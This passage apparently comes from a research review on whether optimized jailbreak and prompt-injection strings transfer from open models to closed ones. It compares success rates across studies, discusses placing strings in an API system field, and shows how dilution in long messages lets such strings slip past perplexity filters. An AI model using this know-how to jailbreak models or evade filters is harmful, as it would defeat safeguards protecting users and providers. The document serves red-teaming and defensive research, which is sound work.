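Reported success rates on GPT-3.5 range from 2% to 99%. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a model to generate suffixes, reports 99% with 100 suffixes per request. It reports 98% for an earlier generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, with the same number of tries. Against GPT-4o, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 22% of requests, also with 100 suffixes each. If every suffix had the same independent chance on every request, 98% would correspond to about 4% per try and 22% to about 0.25%. Real chances vary by request, but the calculation shows how much 100 tries can raise the success rate.

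Even the same method can give very different results. Du and colleagues used the attack developed by Yang and colleagues, with the same source model, Llama-3-8B, and got 14% on GPT-3.5, while the original paper reported 72.2%. The studies may have used different requests, judges or versions of GPT-3.5. The gap is less surprising given that Yang and colleagues saw swings of over 70 points from changing only the requests.

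It is therefore safer to compare closed models within a study.

| Study | GPT-3.5 | Newer closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, one suffix from Vicuna-7B | 82% | Low on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash |
| Yang and colleagues, looser objective | 72.2% | 13.5% on GPT-4 |
| *SALSA*, figures for AmpleGCG-Plus | 98% | 22% on GPT-4o |
| Du and colleagues, strings from Llama-3-8B | 14% | 11% on GPT-4.1 mini, 20% on Gemini 2.0 Flash |

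The first three show a steep drop from GPT-3.5 to newer models. The last doesn't, mainly because its success rate on GPT-3.5 was already low. High success on GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't predict success on later models.

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compares transferred GCG strings with plain requests on GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5. On GPT-4.1, the strings succeeded 31.3% of the time and plain requests 16.3%, so the strings added about 15 points. On GPT-5, both rates were zero, as were those of the readable attacks PAIR and TAP. The paper's own attack, however, succeeded on GPT-5 18.7% of the time.

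Hofer and colleagues found a similar barrier with a different task. They optimized strings on Qwen3-4B to make an agent obey an instruction hidden in a tool result, then tried the same strings unchanged on seven other models.

| Model | Strings for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
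| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on Qwen models with up to 235 billion parameters, nearly 60 times the size of the source model, but mostly failed outside the Qwen family. Size alone therefore can't explain the failures on GPT-5 and Claude. The strings may have depended on training data and formatting, much of which the Qwen models presumably share.

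The source rates are far above the 23% to 24% that the attacks achieved on Qwen3-4B overall, because Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only with strings that had worked at least once on the source. This is sensible, since an attacker could select strings the same way. But a string can pass that test partly by luck, so the source rates and the drop within the family are probably both somewhat inflated. The transfer rates also include any cases where a model would have obeyed the hidden sentence without the optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the sentence alone worked about a quarter of the time in the team-chat tasks. The sample was also small, with 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

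A readable attack succeeded against GPT-5 on some of these tasks. Hofer and colleagues let TAP query GPT-5 directly, and 4.7% of its attempts with universal attacks succeeded. At least one of four attempts worked on 30% of the combinations. TAP had an advantage because its attacks could be adjusted using GPT-5's responses, while the GCG strings were used unchanged.

The newest closed models these studies tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results provide no direct evidence about models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. Strings from one small set of open models had no successes, but a better search might still find some that work.

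### What changes in an API's system field

A search found no studies that optimized a string on an open model and then sent it in the system field of a closed model's API. Pham and Le's poisoned system prompts worked on two closed models, but they were readable and designed to produce wrong answers to trivia questions. The nearest evidence on refusals comes from the front of the user turn, where Yang and colleagues' strings transferred well to GPT-3.5 and Mo and colleagues' defensive prefix worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So strings placed before the request can transfer, but the system field adds some complications.

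The open models used as sources may not have a separate system role. In the templates that Meade and colleagues list, Vicuna's system message is unmarked plain text at the start of the prompt, Llama-2's has its own markers but sits inside those for the user's first message, and Gemma has no system message. Optimizing a string on any of these models therefore can't tune it to exploit a separate system role. Qwen's template has one, but Qwen's markers and training may still differ from those of a closed model, whose template an outsider can't inspect.

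Text that the provider inserts is another unknown. As the first section described, OpenAI may place its own system message before the developer's. Under causal attention, that text can change the vectors at every position in the developer's string. Unknown earlier text also affects a suffix, but the search for a universal suffix puts a different request before it in each training case, which favors strings that work after varied text. When the search is for a universal string in the system message, the text after the string varies, but the same few tokens always come before it. The resulting string may therefore work well with new questions but poorly after unexpected text.

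None of these transfer studies measured how much that matters. An experimenter could measure it on an open model by optimizing a string for the system message, then inserting ordinary provider-style instructions before it and recording the drop in success. Running the same test with a suffix would show whether a string in the system message is more sensitive to the inserted text. The experimenter could also vary the length and content of that text, which is impossible on a closed model.

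A closed model may also split a string into different tokens, wherever the string is in the prompt. This doesn't always prevent transfer, since Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models with different vocabularies. But tokenizer differences limit the search, because combining gradients from several open models is straightforward only if they share a tokenizer. Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Llama-2 with Gemma or Starling for this reason.

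Training on role authority could help or hurt transfer. If a closed model gives more weight to the system field than the source model did, a string placed there might have more influence. But the closed model may have learned from different examples when to distrust system text, and the string would not have been optimized against that training. In an extreme case, Du and colleagues fine-tuned small add-ons to three open models to make suffix searches fail, and strings optimized on the original models then never worked on the altered ones. That training was designed to resist such attacks, so a routine update might reduce transfer much less.

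Filters for improbable text could catch a string that would otherwise work, but their effectiveness depends on how much text they examine at once. They commonly use perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(z_j \mid z_1, \dots, z_{j-1})\right).$$

Suppose each token of a 20-token string has a negative log-probability of 10, while the tokens of ordinary prose average 3. The string alone has a perplexity of about 22,000, compared with 20 for the prose. If the string sits inside a 500-token system message, the average for the whole message is 3.28 and the perplexity is only about 27. A filter that scores whole messages could easily miss the string there, though it would catch the same string in a one-sentence user request. A filter that scores short stretches of text would catch it in either place.

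A perplexity filter's effect on user-turn attacks can vary widely between models. In tests by Du and colleagues, such a filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9%. It cut the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack from 81% to 1% on the same model, but only from 89% to 83% on Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues had warned that a filter that checks text in chunks could still detect their strings. Providers generally don't disclose whether they run such a filter on the system field, the user's text or both.

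A filter that checks the model's answer doesn't depend on the string's position, so moving the string to the system message wouldn't avoid the filter unless the move also changed what the answer looked like. Du and colleagues tested several such filters, and the two best reduced the average success rate of five attacks on three models from 53% to about 1%.

The number of tries matters here too, because a developer with API access can test many strings in the system field and keep any that work, while someone who writes a shared prompt gets only one try. For the prompt writer, the relevant 2023 figures are those for a single suffix, not the 86.6% that came from trying four, and a success rate that allows 100 suffixes per request is of little use.
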